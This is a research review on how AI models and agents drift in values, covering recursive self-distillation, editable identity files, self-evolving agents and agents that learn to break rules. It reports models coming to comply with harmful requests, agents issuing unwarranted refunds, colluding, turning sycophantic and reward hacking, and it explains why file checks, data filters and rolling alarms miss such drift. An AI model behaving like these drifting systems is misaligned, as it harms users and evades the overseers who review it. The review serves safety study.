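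Stroganov concludes that GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt while its answers stayed the same. The comparisons do not fully support this conclusion, because each one compared a version only with the next and could miss a gradual change. The judge also compared the answers by quality, and two equally good answers can express different values.

### Changing profiles in a simulated desert

Stroganov's models started with an empty prompt, so they had no written values to depart from. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) gives each of 25 agents a profile of values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The agents live in a simulated desert with too little water for everyone, and their characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. On every turn, each agent sees two copies of its profile, one that never changes and one that the agent may edit.

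An agent can edit its profile only during reflection. It scores each new memory from 1 to 10 for importance, and when the scores add up to a set total, the reflection threshold, it receives a prompt to consider whether its experiences have really changed it, with a note that most reflections change nothing. This threshold controls how often an agent can edit itself and does not flag drift. To measure drift, the researchers compared the edited profile with the unchanged original.

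The experiment used reflection thresholds of 40, 80 and 150, with one run of 40 time steps for each. Five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. The average step of an agent's first revision rose with the threshold, from 18.6 to 27 to 35. Lower thresholds, which make agents reflect more often, thus led to more edits, but 67 of the 75 profiles did not change.

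In an earlier set of nine runs, which lasted up to 300 steps with a threshold of 60, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. Of these, 27 concerned self-deception, more than any other subject. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a ruthless cult leader, added, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." The reflection prompt never mentions self-deception, but it includes an instruction to compare the agent's earlier self with its present one, which may encourage such language.

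Drift in these runs did not usually lead towards harm. In the runs with different thresholds, the seven ruthless agents together gained two boundaries that protect others at threshold 40, two at 80 and none at 150. A raw count can exaggerate such gains. In one of the earlier runs, the ruthless group gained nine boundaries overall, but only one remained after the researchers removed close paraphrases and boundaries that did not protect anyone else.

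The count can also miss a serious change. The researchers treat a new line as a rewording of an old one if the two share at least 80% of their distinct words and also match closely in sequence. When the character Dross changed a promise not to "kill" harmless people into one not to "kill or harm" them, the change counted as a rewording. Deleting "not" from the original line, "I will not kill someone who is no threat to me", would reverse its meaning but leave ten of its eleven words, so the rule would count that as a rewording too.

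It is also unclear what made the ruthless agents gentler. The desert may have changed the characters, or the model's training to be helpful may have worked against a ruthless role. Separating these explanations would require a run in which the agents have no assigned character, which the researchers have not yet done. There were few runs, and all 25 agents used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One person classified the boundaries by hand. Agents that died early could not revise their profiles. Hale, a greedy water trader, died before his first reflection in six of the nine earlier runs, and in another he revised his profile five times.

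Ng and colleagues also stress that a written boundary may not match what an agent does. The simulation does not enforce the boundaries, and the study did not test whether an agent acted differently after adding one.

### Restoring the file without restoring the behaviour

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, examined behaviour directly to see whether an agent reverts when someone restores its original self-description. Under the original, the agent was to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty; under an edited version, it was to be concise, decisive and sparing with caveats.

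Tallam compared four conditions. The control agent had the original description and no stored memories. A second agent had the edited description and no memories. A third had the edited description and could store memories of five requests from a user who wanted fast, confident answers. For the fourth, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

Each agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, then advised on five difficult situations, such as a suspicious payment and an urgent security patch. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7. In the table, "decisive style" measures how strongly an answer shows the style the edited description specifies, and "match" measures how well the answer fits the description the agent had at the time.

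| Condition | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the original brought it down only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

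(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two-thirds of the shift therefore survived, and the agent's behavior was now something its own description did not support. Tallam compares this to a ratchet because the longer an edit stays in place, the more it can affect what the agent stores, and the less reversing it will achieve.

The experiment does not show that the edited description caused the remaining shift. The memories recorded a user's explicit wishes, including that speed mattered more than completeness, and a careful assistant that remembered them might answer more briefly even with an unedited description. Tallam did not test an agent that had collected the same memories under the original description, which would have separated the two effects. The experiment was also small, with a single judge and models from one company.

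In a second experiment, Tallam replaced the user's wishes with 50 neutral questions and answers about software, using GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tallam measured how far each answer was in meaning from the control agent's answer to the same task. After the original description was restored, about 78% of the distance remained for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These high figures are hard to interpret. Tallam points out that any extra text in the prompt might change the answers, regardless of what the agent had learned under the edited description. The stored answers were also short, which may have encouraged short replies. Each control answer served as its own reference, so its distance was zero by definition. The experiment did not measure how far apart two answers from an unchanged agent would be, so some of the remaining distance could be chance variation.

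The first experiment still reveals a weakness in checks that look only at the visible file. A reviewer who compared the restored description with the original would find no difference at any threshold, even though the agent's answers remained far from the control's. The reviewer needs to give the whole agent, including its memories, the same tasks as the original agent and compare their answers. Repeating the tasks with the memories removed would show whether the change is in the memories.

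Tallam divides an agent into five layers that can change: its original training, the later training that shapes its behaviour, its self-description, its memory, and changes to its weights during use. The self-description is the easiest to read and restore, and changes to the weights are the hardest to see. Tallam therefore recommends regularly comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline record and setting an alarm for when the total deviation grows too large, which amounts to a drift budget. Reviews should also keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing, so a monthly check of the self-description is not enough if the agent's memory changes every day.

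An owner can delete a memory file, although the agent then loses anything useful stored there. Undoing a change to the weights requires a saved copy of the earlier weights.

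## When a model is trained repeatedly on its own answers

Training a model on its own answers changes its weights. These answers cost little to produce, and training on them has improved models' reasoning and ability to follow instructions. A developer can also read the answers before training on them, which seems like a sound check at each step.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two models in this way, starting from answers that were all safe. In the worst cases, the models ended up complying with nearly every harmful request in a standard test. The researchers call this progressive misalignment.

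### One round of self-distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In self-distillation, the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher sees some extra text, called the cue. If the cue is "Answer briefly", the student learns to answer briefly without seeing it. Recursive self-distillation repeats this process, with the trained student as the next teacher.

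A model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let x be the request, f the cue and y the answer, and let h_t be the part of the answer that comes before token t. The model with weights θ is π_θ. Given the request and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are π_θ(· | x, h_t) for the student and π_θ(· | x, f, h_t) for the teacher. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

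KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ),

where v runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when P and Q are identical.

In off-policy training, the teacher writes the answer. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L_off(θ; x, f) = E[ Σ_t KL( sg[π_θ(· | x, f, h_t)] ‖ π_θ(· | x, h_t) ) ], with y drawn from sg[π_θ(· | x, f)].

E is the average over possible answers, and Σ_t adds up the gaps at every token of the answer. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the term in brackets as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher, not the other way round.

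In on-policy training, the student writes the answer without the cue, and the order inside the divergence is reversed:

The loss L_on(θ; x, f) = E[ Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, h_t) ‖ sg[π_θ(· | x, f, h_t)] ) ], with y drawn from sg[π_θ(· | x)], trains the model on answers y that it samples itself given x. At each step t, the loss measures the KL divergence from the model's distribution given x and h_t to its distribution given x, f and h_t. The stop-gradient operator sg blocks gradients through the sampling and the second distribution, so minimizing the loss moves the first distribution toward the second.

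The off-policy loss is high when the student gives a low probability to tokens that the teacher favours. The on-policy loss is high when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. In both cases, one update changes the weights from θ_n to

θ_{n+1} = θ_n − η ∇L(θ_n; x, f),

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The experiments used AdamW, a common refinement of this rule.

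Suppose the request is for help breaking into someone's account and the cue is "Excellent". In an off-policy round, the model is given both and writes an answer, which at first is a refusal. It then calculates the probability of each token in that refusal twice, once with the cue and once without. A single update moves the probabilities calculated without the cue slightly towards those calculated with it. The updated model is again both teacher and student for the next request.

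In an on-policy round, the model writes its refusal, and "Excellent" follows as if it were a user's comment. The teacher then recalculates the probabilities of the same refusal with the comment in its context.

### From refusal to compliance

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained two openly available 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, on only 20 harmful requests about subjects such as weapons, theft and hacking. Both models initially refused the requests or gave a safe answer. The team used three cues: "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests; "Excellent", which has no obvious effect; and "Do not help with my request", which served as a control.

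They then tested the models on other harmful requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests and measures whether a model complies or refuses. StrongREJECT has 313 and measures how harmful each answer is. The original Phi-4 already complied with 26% of the SORRY-Bench requests, and the original Qwen3 with 31%.

After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance reached 94% for Phi-4 and 97% for Qwen3. "I like Owls" had a similarly strong effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. On-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57%, but Qwen3's compliance rose to 73% with "I like Owls". The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same. Results on StrongREJECT followed the same pattern.

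The team also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, a separate model instructed to be friendly and accept refusals. In the on-policy version, this user praised whatever Qwen3 wrote. After an early refusal, it commented, "I appreciate the clear and firm response". Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In the off-policy version, the user stated a preference, such as clear language, before the answer, and compliance reached 64%.

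The instructions required the on-policy user to comment positively on every answer, so the user praised the first unsafe answers as warmly as the refusals. An assistant that learns from polite users could receive much the same feedback.

### How fast the compliance rate rose

Each request in the training set produced one update, so an epoch (one pass through the set) contained 20 rounds. The table divides the total rise in SORRY-Bench compliance by the number of epochs and rounds.

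| Training run | Epochs | Total rise (points) | Average rise per epoch | Average rise per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, off-policy, "I like Owls" | 3 | 63 | 21.0 | 1.05 |
| Phi-4, off-policy, "Excellent" | 4 | 68 | 17.0 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3, off-policy, "Excellent" | 6 | 66 | 11.0 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, on-policy, "I like Owls" | 20 | 42 | 2.1 | 0.11 |

The on-policy run was slower partly because it used a lower learning rate, so the table does not compare the two losses on equal terms.

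Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test a per-step check, but these averages show roughly how one would have performed. Suppose a developer asks each version all 440 questions once and sets the alarm threshold at three standard errors, as in the example of the model that drifts from 2% to 8%. For most of the rise, that threshold would be 9 to 10 points. A check after every epoch with a rolling reference would probably have caught all three off-policy runs early, although the Qwen3 run only just exceeded the threshold. In the on-policy run, an average epoch would have had about a 1% chance of setting off the alarm.

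Checking more often would have made the rolling comparison worse. The off-policy Qwen3 model moved by an average of only 0.55 points per round, so a check after each round would have been hardly more likely to raise an alarm than a check on an unchanged model. Measured against the original model, the expected rise would have crossed the alarm threshold at about round 18, or in the fifth epoch of the slower on-policy run.

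All these estimates assume that compliance rose evenly. If most of the rise came in a few epochs, a rolling check could have caught the change in those epochs, but an average cannot show which ones they were.

The totals also come from each run's worst epoch. The team tested every epoch on a smaller set of questions and reported the one with the highest combined score on the two benchmarks. Using a single epoch for both benchmarks limits the exaggeration, but a developer who stopped at another epoch would have had a less compliant model. The team applied the same rule to the control cue, so the control stayed safe even at its worst epoch.

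The reported results exclude epochs in which more than 5% of the answers were broken, because a model that trains on its own output for long enough starts to repeat itself or echo the cue. The misaligned models in these results scored no lower than before on school mathematics and on following detailed instructions, so a developer who checked only these abilities would have approved the updates.

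Reading the training answers would have revealed more. The first answers were safe, but the model wrote new ones in every round, and they became more compliant as training continued. A developer who checked only the first batch would have missed the change.

### When the requests are harmless too

If the requests are harmless, the training answers may never contain anything objectionable. In early trials, the team found no misalignment after training on randomly generated harmless requests. They then searched for harmless requests that would cause it.

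For each of a set of harmful requests, they collected a compliant answer y⁺ from a model they had already misaligned and a safe answer y⁻ from the original. They measured how strongly the current model preferred the compliant answers with

J(θ) = average of [ log π_θ(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π_θ(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻| ],

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. For every harmless request, they calculated the change in the weights that one round would cause, Δθ, and estimated its effect on J as ∇J · Δθ. They trained on the requests with the highest estimates and repeated the selection at intervals. The harmful requests guided the selection, but the model did not train on them.

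With "Excellent" as the cue, off-policy training on the selected requests raised SORRY-Bench compliance to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. On-policy training raised it to 53% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. Harmfulness scores rose less. With off-policy training, they reached 24% for Qwen3 and 21% for Phi-4, and with on-policy training, Qwen3's score did not increase by a statistically significant amount. Some of the models had apparently stopped refusing without giving much useful help.

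This result shows that harmless data can do damage, but not that it often does. The team needed a misaligned model and a list of harmful requests to find the data, and an ordinary developer would not choose training requests this way.

Mixing in harmless requests also offered little protection. With 15 randomly chosen harmless requests and only five harmful ones, off-policy training brought Qwen3 to 72% compliance and Phi-4 to 90%. On-policy training with the same mixture lowered Qwen3's compliance to 14% but raised Phi-4's to 75%.

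As a possible safeguard, the team reversed the selection and trained on the 20 harmless requests with the lowest estimates. After 200 rounds, Qwen3's compliance had fallen from 31% to 28% off-policy and 23% on-policy. The safeguard failed for Phi-4, whose compliance had risen from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy. This result also casts doubt on the early finding about random requests, at least for Phi-4, because requests picked for their apparent safety should do less harm than random ones.

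### Why the teacher has to change

When "Excellent" or "I like Owls" was added to the requests without any training, the original models complied as often as before or less often. A developer who tested the first teacher would therefore have found it at least as safe as the student and had no warning of what came later.

Two further experiments show that the damage depends on repeated training with a changing teacher. In one, the team trained the original models in the ordinary way on the 20 safe answers that the first teacher had written, and compliance fell slightly. In the other, they ran off-policy self-distillation but kept the original model as the teacher and used the same 20 answers throughout, and compliance did not rise.

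As a simplified example, suppose a cue multiplies the odds of some opening word by 1.1, and the student fully catches up with the teacher in every round. If the word starts with a probability of 1%, the first round raises it to only 1.1%. If the student then becomes the next teacher, the cue multiplies the new odds by 1.1 again, so the probability reaches 6% after 20 rounds and 54% after 50. A frozen teacher gives the training a fixed reference, so the probability never exceeds 1.1%, however long the training lasts.

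Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that something like this happened. They found that the model's token probabilities moved further from the original model's with every epoch, and that the gap was largest in the first few tokens of an answer. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects these first tokens, so a small push there could be enough to turn a refusal into something else. "Do not help with my request" would push the opening towards refusal instead. The team presents this as a hypothesis, and it does not yet predict which cues are dangerous.

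It may also explain why the effect generally grew with size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, so the gap between teacher and student is wider. But smaller models started out more compliant and had less room to rise, and the smallest became less compliant. The trend among the largest models is unclear on SORRY-Bench, where compliance rose by 66 points for the 14B model and 64 for the 32B model, and both ended close to the maximum.

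### Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtering the training data may not stop such drift. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that traits can get past a filter. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could pass to a student in the same way, through data that looked harmless. The paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, states that the trait passed on even after the researchers had removed references to it.

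The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model, the version developers start further training from. A model that trains on its own answers always meets this condition. If a developer replaced a drifted model with a fresh copy of the original and then trained the copy on filtered answers from the drifted model, part of the drift might return.

The evidence has limits. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, and the mechanism is still unclear. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried to include the effect in a larger study but left it out because they could not produce it reliably across models and datasets.

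Subliminal learning also starts from a teacher that already has the trait. In progressive misalignment, the original teacher refused the training requests, and the unsafe behaviour developed during the loop. A filter would therefore find nothing to remove in the first rounds. In later rounds, it might remove every harmful answer and still not prevent the tendency from passing to the next model.

### What gives the drift a direction

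Training on one's own answers does not always lead somewhere. Ordinary training on an answer y moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π_θ(y), which makes that answer more likely. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities, these movements cancel:

Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A small update on a fair sample of the model's own answers therefore has no preferred direction, and only chance variation remains. A cue adds a direction. So does a judge who picks some answers over others, or a program that samples the answers unevenly.

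*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens traits a model already has. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment, contempt for humanity and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". They then trained each new model on text from the one before it. They scored the trait from 1 to 100, using the first model with the trait as a fixed reference, and counted it as amplified if the score was at least 15 points above that reference in any cycle from the fourth on.

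When every cycle began with a fresh copy of the original model, so that only the text carried over, most traits stayed the same or faded. Traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with freely written documents, and this growth was sensitive to small changes in the setup. One model became steadily more "lucky" after starting from 24 example texts, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. With more training data, a trait could persist for at least 20 cycles without growing.

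Preference training gave a different result. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns to make a chosen answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When they continued from the latest weights in every cycle, traits grew reliably, and in some runs they reached an extreme. The growth mostly vanished when they restarted from the original weights instead, and in the one configuration where it remained, it stopped after the second cycle.

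This form of DPO rewards the model for moving away from the original, so growth is not surprising. The researchers also tried ordinary training that continued from the latest weights, but this did not reproduce the growth, according to their online summary, also called *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. Carrying the weights forward was therefore not enough without a push in the same direction in every cycle, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' loop had both.

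Restarting from the original weights effectively limits drift. According to the summary, however, it is unrealistic because it would also prevent developers from building on earlier improvements.

Strong amplification often damaged the text. A developer would notice the damage in one "lucky" model, which ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. But developers cannot rely on visible damage as a warning, because the answers of models that had gone through DPO stayed more coherent, and Phi-4 and Qwen3 lost none of their measured abilities after recursive self-distillation.

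The test used by Roe and colleagues could also have missed smaller changes. It had 12 questions per trait, a single model as the scorer and a threshold of 15 points. A trait that rose by ten points and kept rising after the experiment ended would count as stable. All their models also began with an artificially strong trait, whereas the models in the self-distillation experiments initially refused the training requests.

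Africa and Mani found that the direction of drift can depend on the behaviour. They created 108 models with a known fault and trained each for one round with a method that rewards agreement between a model's own answers. They also prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers, as some methods do, increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, and reduces it if they are less often misaligned. Choosing from more candidates strengthens the effect.

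In the experiments, however, selection explained less than expected. Fine-tuning on the model's own unselected answers accounted for much of the improvement in faults that were unstable to begin with. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. Sycophancy usually got worse, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. A developer who tracked only reward hacking would have recorded an improvement while the model became more sycophantic. The study ran only one round of training, so it cannot show whether these changes would have added up over several rounds.

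### Whether the drift levels off

Studies of repeated training on generated text show how such loops develop over a longer period. They mostly measure wording, variety and accuracy rather than what a model favours or refuses, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight small models write a shared pool of 2,100 texts, then trained a fresh copy of each model on the whole pool and repeated the process. After five generations, common words such as "the" and "of" had fallen from 211 to 78 per thousand words. A separate program measured how far the texts had moved from those of the first generation, and all eight models moved in nearly the same direction.

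This drift slowed sharply. The measure of drift from the start reached 83 units after five generations and rose by only 15 over the next five. Because this measure grows with the square of the distance, the models' straight-line distance from the start grew by about 9% over those last five generations.

The share of common words fell from one generation to the next because a setting in the program that chose the words penalised repetition, and texts repeat common words most. Without the penalty, the share rose.

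In *Break Step* (2026), Liu and Han traced a much faster drift to the random numbers used to sample the text. For every possible next token v, the sampling program draws a random number q_v and picks the token with the largest value of p_v / q_v, where p_v is the model's probability for that token. An unlikely token can therefore be picked if its q_v is very small. The random numbers depend on a starting value called the seed. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every text gets the same random numbers at the same position, and if the seed never changes, the same numbers are used again in every generation.

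The table shows how much variety one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, kept under four ways of setting the seed. Variety here is the share of four-word sequences in the model's texts that are distinct.

| Same random numbers for all texts | Same random numbers in every generation | Variety at the start | Variety after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.96 |
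| No | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Variety collapsed only when all texts shared the same random numbers and every generation reused them. Training made the words favoured by those numbers more likely, and the same numbers then favoured them again. When each generation used new numbers, the favoured words changed and most of the effect cancelled out. Reusing the numbers resembles steady drift and changing them resembles random drift, although the model and the training were the same. After three generations the change was also in the weights, since one phrase still opened 46% of the texts when Liu and Han gave each text its own seed.

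Without the returning numbers, five of the eight models drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent within three generations, but their variety scores stayed high because incoherent text is rarely repetitive, so all eight models would have passed a check that measured only variety.

A single model's output can also settle when the model repeatedly rewrites it without any training. Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, repeatedly fed models their own output and found that the distance from the starting text or image rose and then flattened. The distance stayed smaller if the starting material was in the model's training data. The weights never changed, so the result belongs with those on chains of rewritten texts and does not show that drift levels off under repeated training.

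Keeping original human material in the training data slows the drift. In one comparison from the first of Liu and Han's two studies, a single model, Phi-2, wrote half the texts in the initial pool. Replacing a quarter of the pool with human text reduced the drift over five generations by 20%, and replacing half reduced it by 42%. But the models still moved in the same direction, and might have reached the same place given more generations.

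Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, separated the effect of generated answers from that of repeated training. They trained two small models for four generations, once on human answers throughout and once on each previous generation's answers, carrying the weights over both times. When the larger model trained on generated answers, the share of diseases and chemicals in its answers that also appeared in the source text fell by 24 percentage points. With human answers, the share rose by nearly 9 points. The generated answers also grew from an average of 42 words to 60 without becoming more repetitive, so a reader might have thought they were more thorough.

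Mixing the original refusals into the recursive loop might slow progressive misalignment in a similar way. This is plausible because ordinary training on the 20 original safe answers slightly lowered compliance, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try mixing them into the loop.

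## When an agent learns from its own experience after release

In the self-distillation experiments, a model changed because a developer kept training it. An agent can also change while working for users, often without new training. It may save lessons from finished tasks, write its own tools or rearrange the steps it follows.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) sort these changes into four channels: the model's weights and the agent's memory, tools and workflow. They call it misevolution when an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. Editable identity files work much like memory.

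### What a local review would look at

A reviewer of new weights would probably read some of the training data and run the new model on a few benchmarks. A memory is usually a short text, such as a note that a refund pleased a customer, and the reviewer can check whether it is true and helps with similar tasks. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), where one agent improves the prompts and procedures that another agent uses, a separate gate agent checks for leaked test data and for prompts with too many examples.

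Tools are code, so a reviewer can scan them for security faults and run them on test inputs. *ETA* (2026), a system for agents that perform physical tasks, also checks each update against safety rules that the agent cannot rewrite. A workflow determines how often the agent calls the model and how it combines the answers. Someone reviewing a workflow change would mostly want to know whether accuracy went up.

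These reviews can all be done well and still miss a change in what the agent refuses. Keeping a full record of accepted updates doesn't solve this because, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out, the criterion for accepting updates may itself have changed.

### Better at the task, worse at refusing

Shao and colleagues tested existing self-improving systems before and after self-improvement. Absolute-Zero is a training method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. SE-Agent is a coding agent that turns past attempts into written strategies. AFlow searches for a workflow that solves more problems. The table shows each system's success on ordinary coding tasks and its refusal rate on requests for malicious code. Each system was tested on a different coding benchmark but on the same 160 malicious requests.

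| What changed | Coding success before | Coding success after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B coding model) | 19.9% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6% | 93.3% | 36.3% | 5.6% |

A reviewer who looked only at coding success would have approved all three.

The problem also affected agents that operate a computer. SEAgent trains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. After this training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. It clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before training.

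Reading the training data would not have revealed the decline in safety with Absolute-Zero. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that one of the coding models had generated and found ordinary programming, with nothing explicitly harmful. Yet the model's rate of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. When they instead trained the original model in the ordinary way on the correct solutions, the rate fell further, to 52.25%.

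They suspect that pressure to do well on the task caused the damage, but the comparison cannot establish this because both kinds of training applied such pressure. It does show that a single ordinary training run on harmless solutions can weaken safety, even without a loop. In the self-distillation experiments, ordinary training on the first round's answers did no such damage, but those answers were refusals.

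The AFlow result has a simpler explanation. The improved workflow asks the model for three independent answers and then picks one, which looks harmless and helps with coding. But the step that picks an answer sometimes preferred a more complete piece of malware to a safer one. If it always chose compliance over refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did. With independent attempts and a refusal rate of 36.3%, that would happen in

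0.363³ = 4.8%

of cases, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Three attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the close match may be partly luck.

To test memory, the team also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history of past actions and customer ratings. In one, a service agent's records showed a success rate of 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explaining company policy. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund. In one run, an AI judge rated 14 of GPT-5's 40 answers and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as unsafe. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe answer. The experiment did not measure how often an agent would collect such memories.

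In each of the tool experiment's 25 pairs of tasks, the agent first did a harmless job that might lead it to write a tool, and then a similar job with a hidden risk. Eight models acted unsafely in the second job 65.5% of the time on average. In almost half of these failures, the tool was secure but the agent used it carelessly. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then later used it on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Scanning the tool when the agent wrote it would not have revealed this problem.

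The proposed repairs only partly restored the agents' refusal rates. An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, raised SE-Agent's rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss. A safety instruction for the step that picks an answer raised AFlow's rate from 5.6% to 13.1%, recovering about a quarter.

Repairing the weights looks more successful. Another Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, and extra safety training raised it back to 62.75%. But the fall amounts to 18 of 400 requests and the recovery to 13, so chance could explain much of either. The same model's 6.2-point drop on a safety test with more than 21,000 requests is much stronger evidence of a real decline.

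### Slow erosion and sudden tips

Shao and colleagues also followed two systems over time. They ran Absolute-Zero for 200 training steps and tested it on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety trended downwards throughout, and they describe the damage as cumulative. If a model lost 7 points, as the coding model did, evenly over 20 such intervals, its score would fall by 0.35 points per interval, or one or two requests out of 400. Even the full 7-point loss is only about two standard errors on a test of this size.

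By contrast, their other system, a customer service agent with a growing memory, was stable until round 60 of 100, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings. This episode seems to have triggered the collapse, though the evidence comes from one simulation with only ten test questions at each check.

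In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how agents abandon rules when experience rewards them for doing so. They gave individual agents a role, a rule and a reason to break it. For example, a baker had to buy flour only from Store A, although Store B was cheaper. The rules had no moral significance, and breaking them always earned a higher reward. Each agent made the same kind of decision in six rounds. Its weights stayed the same, but it saw all its earlier choices and rewards.

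The team tested two small models with and without prior training to follow such rules. The training used either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of 64 test cases in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Total rise (points) |
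|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 15.6 |
| with DPO | 29.7 | 28.1 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 |
| with GRPO | 23.4 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 50.0 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 23.4 |
| with DPO | 18.8 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 26.5 |
| with GRPO | 7.8 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 12.5 |

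The training reduced initial rule-breaking far more reliably than it slowed the later increase. Llama with GRPO drifted about half as far as the untrained Llama, but Qwen with GRPO drifted further than the untrained Qwen. All four trained models still broke fewer rules in round 6 than their untrained versions.

A rolling check with an alarm at three standard errors would have missed every step in this table. The largest steps, of about 17 points, are 2.2 standard errors on 64 cases. Comparing round 6 with round 1 would have raised the alarm for one of the six models, Llama with DPO. These estimates treat the rounds as independent samples, and comparing the same cases one by one would be more sensitive.

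In four of these six curves, more than half the rise came between rounds 1 and 2, when the agents first had any experience to look back on. The other two, for the untrained Qwen and Qwen with DPO, climbed more evenly. None shows a long stable period followed by a sudden tip, despite the paper's title. But a smooth average can hide sudden changes, because each agent either keeps the rule or breaks it. If 64 agents flip in different rounds, the average rises gradually.

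Han and colleagues' other single-agent setting used mathematics problems and ran for four rounds. After agents solved easy problems without a calculation tool, they used it less on hard ones, and the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the hard problems fell from 83% to 54%. But it had initially used the tool on only 8% of the hard problems, so using it less cannot explain most of the decline. A later version of the paper describes only a mathematics task for single agents, so the rule-breaking figures come from the original version.

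A group game gives clearer evidence of tipping. Eight agents chose in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, all eight gained 20%; otherwise the colluders lost 20% and the others broke even. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 35.7% of agents trained with GRPO to avoid it. But whenever a group of GRPO agents succeeded in the first round, all its members colluded in the second. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures usually reduced collusion, often to almost nothing by the third round.

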